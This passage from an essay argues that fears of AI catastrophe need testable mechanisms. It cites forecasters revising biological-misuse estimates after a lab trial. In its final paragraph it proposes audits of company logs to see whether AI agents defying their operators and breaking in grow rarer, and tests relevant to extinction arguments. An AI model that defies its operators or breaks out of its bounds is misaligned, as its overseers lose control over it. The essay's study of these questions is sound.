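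Irreversibility doesn't make every fear of catastrophe reasonable. People can imagine countless ways for the world to end, all of them irreversible. Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone means 8,000 expected deaths, so anyone free to make up the probability could justify almost any precaution. Fear and reassurance are both flawed if no evidence could change them. People who fear a particular catastrophe have to explain why it deserves attention ahead of the others, and for that they need a mechanism with steps that somebody can test.

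Forecasters have shown that this is possible for biological misuse. Before they saw the laboratory results, their median estimate was a 0.3% chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. After seeing how little AI had helped, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them, and the median fell to 0.2%. They also said how they would respond if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, and in that case the median would rise to 0.7%.

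Nobody has agreed on such a test for the other fears, but there are candidates. For agents that defy their operators, outside investigators could examine the companies' full logs, with a count of all the tests, to see whether break-ins become rarer as agents become more capable. For extinction, researchers could try to predict from a model's training how it will behave in situations it has never met. Repeated success would weaken the first step of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, and repeated failure would strengthen it. The companies hold most of what investigators would need for either test, so getting answers depends on whether they share it.
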